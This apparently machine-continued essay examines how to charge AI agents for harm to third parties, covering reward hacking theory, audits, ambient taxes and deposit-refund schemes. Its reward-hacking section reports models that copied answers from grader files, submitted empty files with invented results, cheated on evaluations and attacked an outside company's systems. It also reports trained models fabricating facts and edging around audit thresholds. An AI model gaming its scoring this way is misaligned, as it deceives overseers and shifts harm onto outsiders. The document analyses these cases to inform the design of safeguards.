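Harvesters who catch too many fish leave fewer for everyone in later seasons. In *AI-driven Prices for Externalities and Sustainability in Production Markets*, Danassis, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2023) trained a policymaker to set prices in a simulated fishery while harvesters learned how much to catch. The policymaker and the harvesters all used reinforcement learning with neural networks, starting with no knowledge of how the fishery worked and using only what each could observe. The policymaker's reward could include the state of the fish stock, fairness, waste and the welfare of buyers and sellers.

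The researchers compared the learned prices with market equilibrium prices, at which supply equals demand. They measured how far the stock fell below its equilibrium population when fish were scarce.

| | Market prices | Policymaker trained for sustainability |
|---|---|---|
| Average shortfall in the fish stock | 97.3% | 63.3% |
| Runs in which the stock collapsed permanently | 9.79% | 2.24% |
| Shortest run, out of 500 steps | 48 steps | 258 steps |

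The learned prices left far more fish, although the stock was still well below its equilibrium population. Danassis and colleagues report that the policymaker achieved this with essentially no loss on its other objectives. Like the LOPT tax planner, it found useful prices by trial and error.

This is evidence from trained agents that a learned price can reduce harm, but the comparison with market prices does not show whether the harvesters influenced the price. They may have had a reason to, since their rewards depended on future prices as well as current ones. In The AI Economist, agents learned to time their income when the planner's tax rates rewarded it. A direct test would train one group of harvesters against a policymaker that responds to their catches, and another against the same sequence of prices fixed in advance. If the harvesters were steering the price, the first group's catches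 would differ from the second's in the direction that led to better prices for them later.

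## Reward hacking and what trained agents have been seen to do

An agent that moves harm to an unmeasured road, inflates a baseline or steers a learned price raises its own reward while lowering total welfare. This is reward hacking, which researchers have defined formally and measured in recent language models.

### When a charge is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a true reward, which describes what the designer wants, with a proxy, which is what the agent receives. A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the average total reward from following it. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which:

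J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) < J_true(π′)

An agent that switches from π′ to π then gets more proxy reward but less true reward. When an agent is charged for harm, the true reward is its own gain minus all the harm it does to others, and the proxy reward is its own gain minus the charge.

Suppose the main road in the delivery example has an accurate sensor, and the sensor on the side street registers 4 of the 6 units of harm there. For a trip worth 10, the rewards are:

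| Choice | Own gain | Harm | Charge | True reward | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 10 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Side street | 9 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Depot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The charge is wrong, but both rewards rank the three choices in the same order. An agent that always makes the best choice for itself will use the main road, as it should. But learning agents often mix their choices, especially early in training, and the two rewards rank some mixtures differently:

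| Policy | True reward | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Main road 70% of the time, side street 30% | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| Main road 90% of the time, depot 10% | 5.4 | 5.4 |

This charge is hackable because the agent earns 0.3 more from the policy that is worse for total welfare. This happens because the charge makes the side street too attractive relative to the depot. Compared with using the main road, using the side street lowers total welfare by 3 but lowers the agent's reward after the charge by only 1, while staying at the depot lowers both by 6.

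Skalse and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that this problem is almost unavoidable. Suppose the agent can follow some policy and any small variation in its probabilities. Then a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the available policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action, but it assumes nothing about how the world responds to the agent.

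The charge can still rank policies in the wrong order when we consider only policies that are close to the best for the agent, or only policies with almost no randomness. In the example, this happens with one policy that uses the side street 3% of the time and another that uses the depot 1% of the time.

An exact difference reward passes the test because it ranks the agent's policies in the same order as total welfare. The theorem therefore permits exact charges but rules out a guarantee for approximate ones.

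If the agent has only a finite list of policies, there is always a proxy that is unhackable and informative without ranking every policy as the true reward does. Suppose the agent must choose one of the three options outright for a trip worth 10. If the sensor on the side street registered 3 units of harm instead of 4, the proxy reward would be 6 for both roads and 0 for the depot. The proxy would not distinguish the two roads, but it would never rank a worse option above a better one. That can change if the trip is worth less. For a trip worth 6, the side street would have a proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of −1, so if roadworks closed the main road, the agent would take the side street although the van should stay at the depot.

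Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about incomplete objectives predicts very large losses, but it applies under more restrictive conditions than hackability does. Hackability includes even tiny losses and policies that an agent might never try. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who trained agents on deliberately imperfect rewards and found reward hacking in five of nine settings.

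### When third parties bear the cost

Reward hacking usually hurts the person who set the task. A programmer whose agent fakes a test result ends up with a program that doesn't work, and will probably notice. But when a delivery company's agent games a charge for harm to others, the company still gets its parcels delivered and pays less. The residents of the side street bear the harm, and they may not know that an agent sent the vans or whom to tell.

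*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses this problem for agents that place orders on a company's behalf. An order can affect a rival's revenue or the safety of workers who never authorised the agent to act. It argues that making an agent's owner bear the cost of a harm requires tracing the harm to an actor, which in turn requires a record linking the agent's decisions to its actions. Most known cases of reward hacking come from settings where somebody could check the result. Gaming that hurts only outsiders could therefore be more common than the known cases suggest, but those cases cannot show how common it is.

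Charges for harm also differ from most tests of reward hacking because other agents respond. Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, describes five ways other agents can cause an agent to fail when it could have done well. The agent that fails can be the designer's pricing program. The table applies the five categories to a charge for harm.

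| Failure | Example under a charge |
|---|---|
| Accidental steering | Several companies together cause more harm than the designer allowed for |
| Coordination failure | Companies that could share a quiet delivery slot spend money competing for it |
| Adversarial optimisation | An agent predicts how the program sets prices and exploits its mistakes |
| Input spoofing and filtering | An agent sends the program false records or hides true ones |
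| Goal co-option | An agent takes control of the program that calculates the charge |

The last row covers tampering. Manheim's example of adversarial optimisation is Enron, an energy company that legally scheduled maintenance of power lines and plants to move electricity prices in its favour.

Accidental steering can happen without any gaming. Suppose each of the first ten vans on a street at night does harm worth 1, and each further van does harm worth 5 because the residents can no longer sleep. The designer tests one company's agent, which sends six vans, and sets the charge at 1 per van, which matches the harm exactly. Three companies then use the same agent, and each agent sends six vans, as it did in the test. The 18 vans do harm worth 10 + 8 × 5 = 50, but the companies pay only 18.

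Skalse and colleagues' definition applies to a fixed environment, so this charge would count as safe in the test but might count as hackable once the other companies arrive. A designer therefore has to test a charge with as many agents as will use the road.

Manheim's paper offers toy models and examples, not experiments. In one real example, two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until a biology book cost tens of millions of dollars. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) classifies such failures differently, separating agents that fail to cooperate despite sharing a goal from agents whose goals conflict. It also lists risk factors, such as feedback loops, that can affect either group.

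### Language models that exploit their scoring

The clearest evidence about trained models comes from tests of their work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested language models as agents that could run programs and edit files. The tasks resembled ordinary data and software work, such as finding the cause of a fault in a large log or making a program run faster. Each of the four families of tasks had six steps, and some runs linked up to seven tasks so that later ones depended on earlier results.

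The agents could take shortcuts. One task asked for certain identification numbers from a 50-megabyte log. Searching the log honestly took about eight operations, but OpenAI's o3 found a file meant for the grader that listed the answers and copied them in two operations. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train and evaluate a model. It read the checking program, saw that the program never opened the model, and submitted an empty file in place of the model, along with invented results.

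Thaman scored correctness and exploitation separately, using a grader outside the agents' reach to recalculate the answers and fixed rules to search the logs for six kinds of exploit, including leaked answers, tampering and skipped steps. A manual check found three false alarms among 50 flagged runs and no missed exploits among 50 unflagged runs. The table shows the exploit rates for five of the 13 models.

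| Model | Training after the initial stage | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Mainly supervised examples | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | Reinforcement learning as one part | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | Mainly reinforcement learning | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Reinforcement learning as one part | 0.0% | 1.8% |

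The comparison between the two DeepSeek models is the most informative because they share the same architecture and initial training. But their later training differed in more than the use of reinforcement learning, and Thaman describes the result as a strong association, not proof that reinforcement learning caused the difference. The numbers are also small. The confidence intervals are consistent with about 275 scored attempts per model, which would mean roughly two exploits by V3 and 38 by R1-Zero, though that gap is too large to be due to chance. The breakdown by task family is less reliable because it gives V3 rates between 0.4% and 0.8%, when one exploit in a family of about 70 attempts would already be 1.4%.

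The harder tasks kept the same shortcuts but made honest work longer. A successful honest solution typically took 23 operations instead of 12. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, though for a model with a rate near zero, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, the increase could be chance. The overall pattern suggests that models exploit a score more often when honest work takes more effort. If this carries over to charges for harm, a higher charge could lead to more gaming, because reducing harm honestly usually gets harder as the agent does more of it.

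Thaman also tested a more secure version of the environment, with stricter checks and fewer files that the agent could access. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before. This worked because the grader knew the correct answers. A designer who charges an agent for harm on a street without a sensor has nothing comparable to check against.

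The rates depend heavily on the test. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in artificial machine-learning tasks and classed 57.1% of runs by seven leading agents as reward hacking. Prompting the agents about validity lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. Thaman's models often described an exploit as a sensible way to save time, but the agents in *BAITBENCH* frequently submitted results they had recognised as invalid. Agents can therefore reward hack without knowing that they are breaking a rule, and may still do so when they know.

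Cheating can also make it hard to tell what a model can do. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It estimated the model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test or used a forbidden strategy.

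| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Discarding the runs removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, so the resulting estimate could be anywhere from 13 to 11,400 hours. The detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model METR had tested with the same software, although METR notes that the wording of instructions can affect such rates.

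In a more serious case, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concludes that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. This reward hacking harmed a third party, because Hugging Face had no part in setting the task.

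None of these studies tested a charge for harm to others. They show that trained models can find and use flaws in a score, but the models mostly used them to get credit for work they had not done. To game a charge, a model must notice that an action lowers a deduction and judge that the saving outweighs the action's drawbacks. The agents in The AI Economist that learned to time their income came closer to this, but they were gaming an income tax.

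### A water tax without a sensor

Shi, Frantz and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems*, do put a Pigouvian charge into a simulation with language models. They modelled nine farming households along the Amu Darya, a river in Central Asia, for 100 years. Each household decides how many fields to irrigate, and water taken upstream leaves less for the farms and fish downstream. In one version, a household's payoff includes this deduction:

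tax = τ × (own fields + neighbour's fields) × own fields

The number τ sets the strength of the tax. With τ at 0.25, a household that plans six fields next to a neighbour with four pays 0.25 × 10 × 6 = 15. A seventh field raises the household's tax to 19.25 and the neighbour's from 10 to 11, even if the neighbour is the one losing water, so the tax only roughly follows the harm.

| Strength of the tax, τ | Poorest household after 100 years | Richest household after 100 years | Households both farming and fishing |
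|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −246 | 3,310 | 6.3% |
| 0.25 | 4,042 | 4,620 | 100% |
| 1 | 3,950 | 4,550 | 100% |

Without the tax, the upstream households took so much water that most of the others fell into debt. A tax of 0.25 left even the poorest household better off than the richest had been without it. Raising the tax to 1 made little further difference and slightly lowered wealth.

Shi and colleagues also told language models playing farmers to act altruistically. In every version with an altruistic prompt, at least one household still ended up in debt. With the tax, the language models only helped set up the game, and a mathematical program then calculated the households' best moves. The results therefore don't show that language models respond better to taxes than to instructions.

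The households also had no measurement to manipulate. The simulation calculates the tax from the number of fields a household plans to irrigate, and a household can never irrigate more than it plans, so it cannot irrigate in secret. The tax could not push households from farming into fishing either, because a separate game determines how much each one fishes, and fishing takes no time away from farming. The result shows what a tax can achieve when it is charged on the harmful decision itself.

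### Charging for an estimate of harm

A 2026 simulation comes closer to the conditions in which gaming could occur. Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, charge agents for harm that a program can only estimate. It combines four signals into a score between −1 and 1: progress on the task, the amount of rework, objections from checkers, and the other party's engagement. It then converts the score into p, the probability that the interaction was beneficial, and each party pays:

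charge = ρ × (1 − p) × h

Here h is the harm done by a bad interaction, and ρ is the share of the estimated harm that the party must bear.

An agent could game this charge by making its partner more engaged without doing less harm. Engagement makes up a fifth of the score, so raising it from 0 to 1 can lift the score from 0.5 to 0.7. With h at 2 and ρ at 1, the charge then falls by about 26%, from 0.54 to 0.40.

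However, the agents in the main experiments follow fixed scripts and cannot learn to do this. When Aiersilan and Savitt raised ρ from 0 to 1, the estimated harmfulness of the interactions stayed at 0.315, and total welfare fell from 262 to −67. They conclude that making agents bear the full harm was unsustainable in this setting, and attribute the drop in welfare to the agents' inability to adapt.

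Welfare fell by almost exactly 33 for every 0.1 increase in ρ, as it would if the charges left the system. We can infer from the figures that both parties paid the charge, so they paid for the harm twice when ρ was 1. When ρ was 0.5, they together paid for it once and welfare was still 97, so the interactions were worth having on average, even after subtracting the estimated harm.

In a companion simulation with full charges, the system also adjusted which interactions it accepted. Estimated harmfulness fell by 34%, but the estimate came from the same kind of score that set the charge, so the result would have looked just as good if agents had gamed the score. The reported tests with language models, including Claude and GPT-4o Mini, did not vary the charge.

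Language models may also fail to respond to a penalty at all. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), four players each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 to every player, so a player who keeps a token gains 0.6 and the other three lose 1.2 in total. When players can punish one another, people contribute about 12 tokens more in the final round, but the language models contributed between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens less. A language model that leaves a charge unchanged may be ignoring it, so researchers need to rule this out before concluding that the charge resists gaming.

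### An experiment to detect gaming

Researchers could test for gaming with a simulated version of the delivery problem. They would train language-model agents on their reward after the charge, with a sensor on the main road only, and keep a separate record of the harm on both roads. The record must play no part in training or in choosing which agents to keep. If trips of every value from 0 to 10 are equally common, each ten trips would produce one of these results:

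| How the agent responds | Total charge | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the charge | 40 | 40 |
| Drops trips worth less than 4 | 24 | 24 |
| Moves to the side street | 0 | 54 |

A designer who saw only the charge would mistake the last agent for the best. A second group should train with accurate sensors on both roads. If this group doesn't reduce its harm to about 24, the agents have not learned to respond to charges, and the test with one sensor provides little evidence about gaming.

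The researchers should then vary the cost of the detour, which is 1 in the example. An agent that uses the side street to save money should return to the main road once the detour costs more than 4. If it stays on the side street even then, something other than the charge is probably keeping it there. They could also move a trained agent to a new town with a different unmonitored street. An agent that finds the new street without further training has learned to look for gaps in the measurement, not just to follow one profitable route.

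The same experiment could test whether Thaman's comparison of the DeepSeek models applies to charges. Copies of one model would receive the same examples of delivery planning, but only some would then be trained with reinforcement learning on the reward minus the charge. This would separate the effect of reinforcement learning from other differences between models. Repeating the test with several companies on the same roads would show whether agents that behave well alone still do so together.

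## Charging for costs the designer cannot observe

Researchers who test for gaming in a simulator can record all the harm. Outside a simulator, the designer may not know which road a van took, how much noise it made, which company sent it or how much the residents minded. Economists have studied remedies for each kind of missing information, but each remedy gives an agent new ways to lower its charge.

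| What the designer cannot see | Possible remedy | How an agent can game it |
|---|---|---|
| The action | Check a random sample and penalise violations | Learn what the auditors check, and when |
| Who caused the harm | Charge every agent for the total | Collude, or open extra accounts |
| The harm itself | Charge for inputs, or take a deposit and refund it on proof of good behaviour | Switch to inputs that carry no charge, or fake the proof |
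| How much the victims mind | Ask the victims | Move the harm to people who rarely complain |

### Random audits

When the only sensor is on the main road, the delivery agent gains 3 by sending a van down the side street. Suppose inspectors now watch the side street at random times and catch 10% of the trips. The agent compares its gain of 3 with a tenth of the penalty, so the penalty has to exceed 30. In general:

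penalty > gain ÷ chance of detection

If the designer also takes back the 3 that the agent saved, a penalty above 27 is enough. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which proposes a way to check contractors that fine-tune language models, uses this second version of the formula.

A penalty just above 30 is still too low if roadworks close the main road. A trip by the side street does harm worth 6 and adds 1 to the cost of driving, so it is worthwhile only if it is worth more than 7 to the company. With an expected charge of about 3, the agent makes every trip worth more than about 4. A penalty of 60 raises the expected charge to 6, which equals the harm.

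The penalty must also grow with the number of violations, unless the company loses what it gained from them. Suppose an auditor checks 10 of a company's 200 trips. *ReplayAudit* calculates the penalty needed as a multiple of the total gain, assuming that the company loses the whole gain if the auditor finds any violation. The multiple falls from 19 for one violation to 3.38 for five and 1.45 for ten, because the auditor becomes more likely to find at least one. For the delivery company, that means penalties of 57, about 51 and about 44. But if the company keeps what it saved, a single penalty of 57 will not stop it from sending all 200 trips down the side street, which saves 600. To prevent that, the penalty must be more than 60 for each bad trip in the sample.

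Some designers cannot impose a large enough penalty. If a company has only 20 to lose, inspectors have to catch more than 15% of its trips to deter it. An agent that its owner can delete and restart under a new name may have nothing to lose, unless the designer makes the owner pay a deposit. High penalties also give agents more reason to avoid detection. Suppose the agent can cut its chance of detection from 10% to 2% by spending 1 per trip to avoid the inspectors' usual hours. With a penalty of 60, its expected penalty falls from 6 to 1.2. The side street then costs it 3.2 in total, less than the charge of 4 on the main road.

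*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) models people who can either earn a credential or fake it. In this model, detection and penalty affect a person's choice only through their product, but combinations with the same product can affect welfare differently.

Designers can save money by checking some reports more often than others, but how they choose affects what agents report. If companies report their own trips and the designer audits those that report many trips by the side street, a company can avoid audits by reporting none. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested a similar rule on language models that had to say which factors influenced a decision. When giving a factor more importance raised the chance of a check, the models more often reported that a real influence had no effect. The paper treats this as evidence of the direction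 of the effect, not of how the models would eventually behave. In its simulation of a fully rational agent, answers became honest again when every report had at least a minimum chance of being checked.

The delivery designer should therefore keep checking companies that report no trips by the side street, since reporting none saves them money. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) analyses designers who can set a separate audit probability for each possible report and who pay for each audit. It cautiously assumes that agents settle on whichever stable pattern of misreporting is worst for the designer.

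### Penalties that an agent rarely meets in training

A person can read that the fine is 300 and the chance of detection is 1%, but an agent that learns only from its rewards has to discover both. If it tries the side street 100 times, there is a 37% chance that it is never fined and so learns that the side street is free. If the chance of detection were 10%, it would almost certainly be fined several times.

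Rare penalties also make rewards noisier. A penalty of 30 with a 10% chance and a penalty of 300 with a 1% chance both average 3 per trip, but their standard deviations are 9 and about 30. An agent therefore needs roughly eleven times as many trips to estimate the second average equally well. In a simulator, the designer can avoid this by deducting the average penalty from the reward for every trip down the side street, but only if they already know the side street is a problem.

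*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested how rare penalties affect trained models. Small language models were trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of human judges. The average score from two larger reward models stood in for the true quality of an answer. Without audits, the trained models exploited whatever their reward model scored too highly. One reward model overrated confident detail, and the models trained on it invented facts about nonexistent studies, laws, towns and the like in 97% to 100% of tests. Another overrated a show of diligence, and the models trained on it left 67% to 98% of plain factual questions unanswered.

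In the audited runs, the researchers checked a random share of the answers, replaced their ordinary scores with their true quality, and deducted a fine if the ordinary score had exceeded the true quality by more than a set tolerance. Auditing 20% of answers instead of 2%, with the expected fine held constant, increased the share of comparisons that the model's answers won by about 4 percentage points. Rare audits with severe fines were barely better than no audits.

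This suggests that a designer who trains an agent should prefer frequent, mild penalties to rare, severe ones. Training normally used 512 answers per step, so even a 2% audit rate would mean about ten audits per step, and the models probably did not fail simply because they were never fined. But each audit in this experiment also gave the model an accurate score, and frequent audits provided ten times as many of these scores. Part of the improvement could therefore come from better scores rather than more certain punishment.

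Wang and colleagues also tried targeted audits, which checked an answer whenever one reward model scored it much higher than another did. These were no more effective per audit than random ones. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold for an audit, which the researchers call a first sign that the models were learning to evade the rule. This small effect is among the few pieces of evidence that trained models game audits.

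### Checking the auditors in Gujarat

Audits help only if the auditors report what they find. The Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit yearly audits since 1996, but the plants chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a randomised trial of a different arrangement at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat.

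About half the plants kept the old system. The others each received a randomly assigned auditor, whom the researchers paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of these auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, the auditors' reports were nearly useless. The auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particles from boilers, but 59% of the engineers' readings at those plants were above it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were just below the limit, at between 75% and 100% of it, compared with only 19% of the engineers' readings. The low price of audits helps to explain this. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about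 40,000, so many auditors had evidently not taken all the readings they reported.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the difference came from their incentives and not from a better choice of auditor. In a survey about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with the new system, mainly because the dirtiest plants had cut their emissions. Those plants had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

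Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so the trial does not show how much the repeat readings achieved alone. Under the new system, auditors still reported 39% of their particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings. Plants could also game the system by running their filters harder on audit days, which they knew in advance, much as American cities cleaned their air on monitored days.

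The trial is strong evidence about firms, and it suggests a way to reduce the cost of auditing software agents. A designer who cannot watch every agent may still be able to recheck a fifth of the auditors' work. The designer also has to choose and pay the auditors, because otherwise an agent's owner can shop for a lenient auditor.

### Taxes and audits among simulated agents

Aiersilan and Savitt's charge for estimated harm reduced welfare without making interactions safer. They also tested other measures in the same simulation, changing one setting at a time and averaging the results over five runs.

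| Measure | Setting | Estimated harmfulness | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audits | None | 0.299 | 112 |
| | 50% of interactions | 0.300 | 107 |
| Tax on each interaction | None | 0.294 | 136 |
| | 30% | 0.313 | 72 |
| Freezing agents above a limit on harmfulness | Limit of 0.20 | 0.335 | 38 |
| | Limit of 0.35 | 0.300 | 109 |
| | Limit of 0.80 | 0.327 | 147 |

The audits changed almost nothing. Aiersilan and Savitt suggest that even rare audits may already have had their full effect, or that the penalties were too small. A simpler explanation is that audits cannot deter agents that mostly follow fixed scripts. The results therefore show the cost of audits when agents don't respond to them, but provide little evidence about deterrence.

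The tax also applies to every interaction, whether harmful or beneficial, so even an agent that could learn would have little reason to prefer the beneficial ones.

The comparison behind the paper's headline result, that strict governance cut welfare by 40% without improving safety, also cannot separate the effect of the rules from other differences between the scenarios. The strict scenario had seven agents, including an adversarial one, while the baseline had five and no adversary. The two scenarios also used different values for benefits and harms.

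One scenario included "threshold dancers", agents scripted to stay just inside the limit at which the system would freeze them. Estimated harmfulness rose to 0.353, the highest among the scenarios with reported figures. In a companion simulation, an agent cut its costs by 98% over 579 interactions and passed every pass-or-fail test, even though its work got steadily worse. Continuous measures of quality detected the decline. Both cases suggest that a designer should not make the charge depend on a single cutoff.

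The language-model runs were small and had different purposes. Agents running on Llama 3.1 8B proposed eight times as many interactions as scripted agents but earned about the same payoff. In a market with deceptive traders, GPT-4o Mini rejected about 73 of 80 proposals. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and Sonnet adversarial instructions in 54 episodes and found no significant effect in any of 19 statistical comparisons.

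Claude agents told to be safe were estimated to be slightly more harmful than others, because the scoring program treated their cautious language as uncooperative. A charge based on that score would be higher for an agent that was careful. A learning agent could lower its charge by sounding more cheerful.

### Charging everyone for the total

Sometimes a designer can measure the total harm but not who caused it. For example, when fertiliser from many farms drains into one river, a sensor in the river can measure the total but not each farm's share. In *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control* (1985, published in a journal in 1988), Segerson proposed charging every farm for the total. The economist Karp calls this an "ambient tax".

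Suppose five delivery companies use the same neighbourhood. A meter there measures all the harm, H, and the designer sets a target, T. Each company pays H − T, the whole excess and not a fifth of it. Write v for a company's own gain, a and b for two moves it could make, and o for the moves of the other companies. The target is the same for every move, so it cancels, like the subtracted term in the difference reward. The company's gain from choosing a instead of b is:

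reward(a) − reward(b) = [v(a) − v(b)] − [H(a, o) − H(b, o)]

If the move does not affect the other companies' own gains, the right-hand side is the change in total welfare, so the reward is factored. A company that sends a van down the side street pays 6 more than if it had kept the van at the depot, even though nobody knows whose van it was.

This would no longer work if the companies split the bill. If each paid a fifth of the excess, a company whose trip by the main road did harm of 4 would pay only 0.8 for it. The company would make the trip even if it was worth only 3, which would reduce total welfare by 1.

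The undivided charge collects far more than the harm. If the harm is 20 above the target, the five companies pay 100 altogether, and if it is 20 below, the designer pays them 100 for a benefit worth 20. Segerson notes this problem and considers replacing some or all of the charge with a fixed penalty for exceeding the target. Suppose each trip by the main road raises the chance of exceeding the target by 2 percentage points. A penalty of 200 then costs the company an average of 4 per trip. The designer could also combine the two by charging each company a fifth of the excess, which adds 0.8 per trip, and setting the penalty at 160 to make up the other 3.2. The five companies' combined subsidy would then never exceed the benefit.

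However, an agent that can read the meter can exploit a fixed penalty. Once the month's harm is certain to exceed the target, further trips do not increase the penalty. The agent does best to hold back trips while the total is close to the target and send all the remaining ones once it can no longer meet the target.

Segerson's proof assumes that each polluter takes the others' behaviour as given. If the five companies cooperate, they count all five payments, so a trip that does 4 of harm adds 20 to the group's charges, and they drop every such trip worth less than 20. Dropping a trip worth 10 lowers total welfare by 6, but the group gains 10 because its charges fall by 20. Collusion under this scheme therefore makes the neighbourhood too quiet. A company with several accounts has the same incentive, and when the harm is below the target, every extra account earns another subsidy.

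Companies also bear risks they cannot control. If one company makes 50 extra trips by the side street, each of the other four pays an extra 300. Segerson acknowledges that polluters may have to pay for bad luck, such as the weather, and that a farmer can refuse the scheme only by giving up farming. A careful company might leave the neighbourhood even though its own deliveries did more good than harm.

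A charge on the total is hard for an agent to learn from because the other companies' trips add noise to its reward. A reward equal to total welfare has the same problem. The designer can reduce the noise by adjusting the target for weather and traffic, and Segerson suggests seasonal adjustments. This leaves the incentives intact if the adjustment does not depend on anything the agent can influence, such as its own past record.

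The meter also has to cover the whole neighbourhood, or the agent will send its vans through the unmeasured part. These results come from theory and arithmetic, so learning agents could behave differently.

### Charging for inputs

A designer who cannot measure the route or the noise can charge for an input that contributes to the harm. *Nonpoint Pollution Control* (2003) lists input taxes among the alternatives economists have considered when emissions are hard to observe.

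In the delivery example, the designer could charge 4 for each van that leaves the depot. A trip worth v then earns the company v − 4 by the main road and v − 5 by the side street. The agent takes the main road and drops trips worth less than 4, and the designer needs no sensor on either road. A charge on departures works better here than a charge on the main road alone because the agent can't avoid it by taking the side street.

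The charge works only because the main road is already the cheaper route. If the side street saved the company 1 instead of costing it 1, the agent would use it and pay the same charge for more harm. The charge also gives the company no reason to buy quieter vans. Segerson similarly criticizes taxing soil erosion to protect rivers, because the land that erodes fastest is not always the land that pollutes most.

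Recent proposals would apply input charges to AI. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) discusses taxes on data centres' electricity, on carbon emissions and on the number of calculations a company performs. It also describes a "token tax", a charge on each piece of text that an AI company sells, and argues that this would penalise wasteful use.

Such taxes may work well for the harm done by generating electricity, but they are poor substitutes for a charge on what an agent does, because planning a harmful trip can take as little computing as planning a harmless one. An agent could also save tokens by not checking whether its plan would hurt anyone.

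A tax can still help indirectly. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* points out that the revenue can help a regulator enforce other rules. For instance, a token tax could pay for audits of side streets.

### Deposits and refunds

A deposit requires the agent to prove that it behaved well to get its money back, so the designer does not have to catch it misbehaving. Fullerton and Kinnaman, in *Garbage, Recycling, and Illicit Burning or Dumping*, show why this can be better than a charge for household waste. If every household either recycles its rubbish or leaves it for collection, the best collection fee equals the cost of the service plus the environmental harm. But a fee also encourages people to dump or burn rubbish, which the authorities cannot tax directly. When people can do this, the best fee becomes negative, meaning that the authorities should tax all goods at purchase and refund part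 of the tax for proper disposal.

Suppose proper disposal of an item costs society 1 and dumping it costs society 6. If a household has to pay a collection fee of 1 but can dump the item for free, it will dump it. Suppose the authorities instead charge a tax of 6 at purchase and refund 5 for proper disposal. The household then pays 1 if it disposes of the item properly and 6 if it dumps it, even if the authorities never find the dumped rubbish.

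The delivery designer can do the same with the single sensor on the main road. Each van pays 6 when it leaves the depot and gets 2 back if the sensor records it.

| Choice | Charge on the main road only | Deposit of 6 and refund of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at the depot | 0 | 0 |
| Main road | v − 4 | v − 4 |
| Side street | v − 1 | v − 7 |

The last column equals the agent's reward under a perfect charge on both roads. Using the sensor to charge for trips pushed vans onto the side street, but using it to pay refunds gives them a reason to pass the sensor.

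The agent now gains by avoiding the deposit or collecting refunds it has not earned. It might hire freelance drivers, whose vans don't start from the depot and so incur no deposit, or drive one van past the sensor several times to collect several refunds. The designer can prevent the second trick by limiting refunds to one per deposit. Since the refund is smaller than the deposit, an agent also can't profit by making trips just to collect refunds. The chemical plants that made waste gas in order to destroy it could profit because they received credits for destroying the gas but had paid no deposit for making it.

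Deposits work less well when good behaviour leaves no proof. A van that passes a sensor is easy to record, but an agent cannot easily prove that it sent nobody misleading messages. The designer would have to inspect all its messages, or go back to auditing a sample.

### Asking the people who bear the harm

Only the residents know how much they mind the noise. If their reports determine the charge, they have reason to exaggerate the harm, especially if they receive the money. Even if they receive nothing, a higher charge gives them a quieter street. Suppose a trip is worth 9 to the company and does harm worth 4 to one resident. If the resident reports 10, the company drops the trip and total welfare falls by 5.

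Clarke's payment rule removes this incentive by making the resident pay for the effect of the report. A resident who stops the trip would owe 9, the value that the company loses, to avoid harm worth only 4. But many people would object to making victims pay. The rule also fails if two residents each report 10, because neither then pays anything, just as the agent that bid under two names paid nothing.

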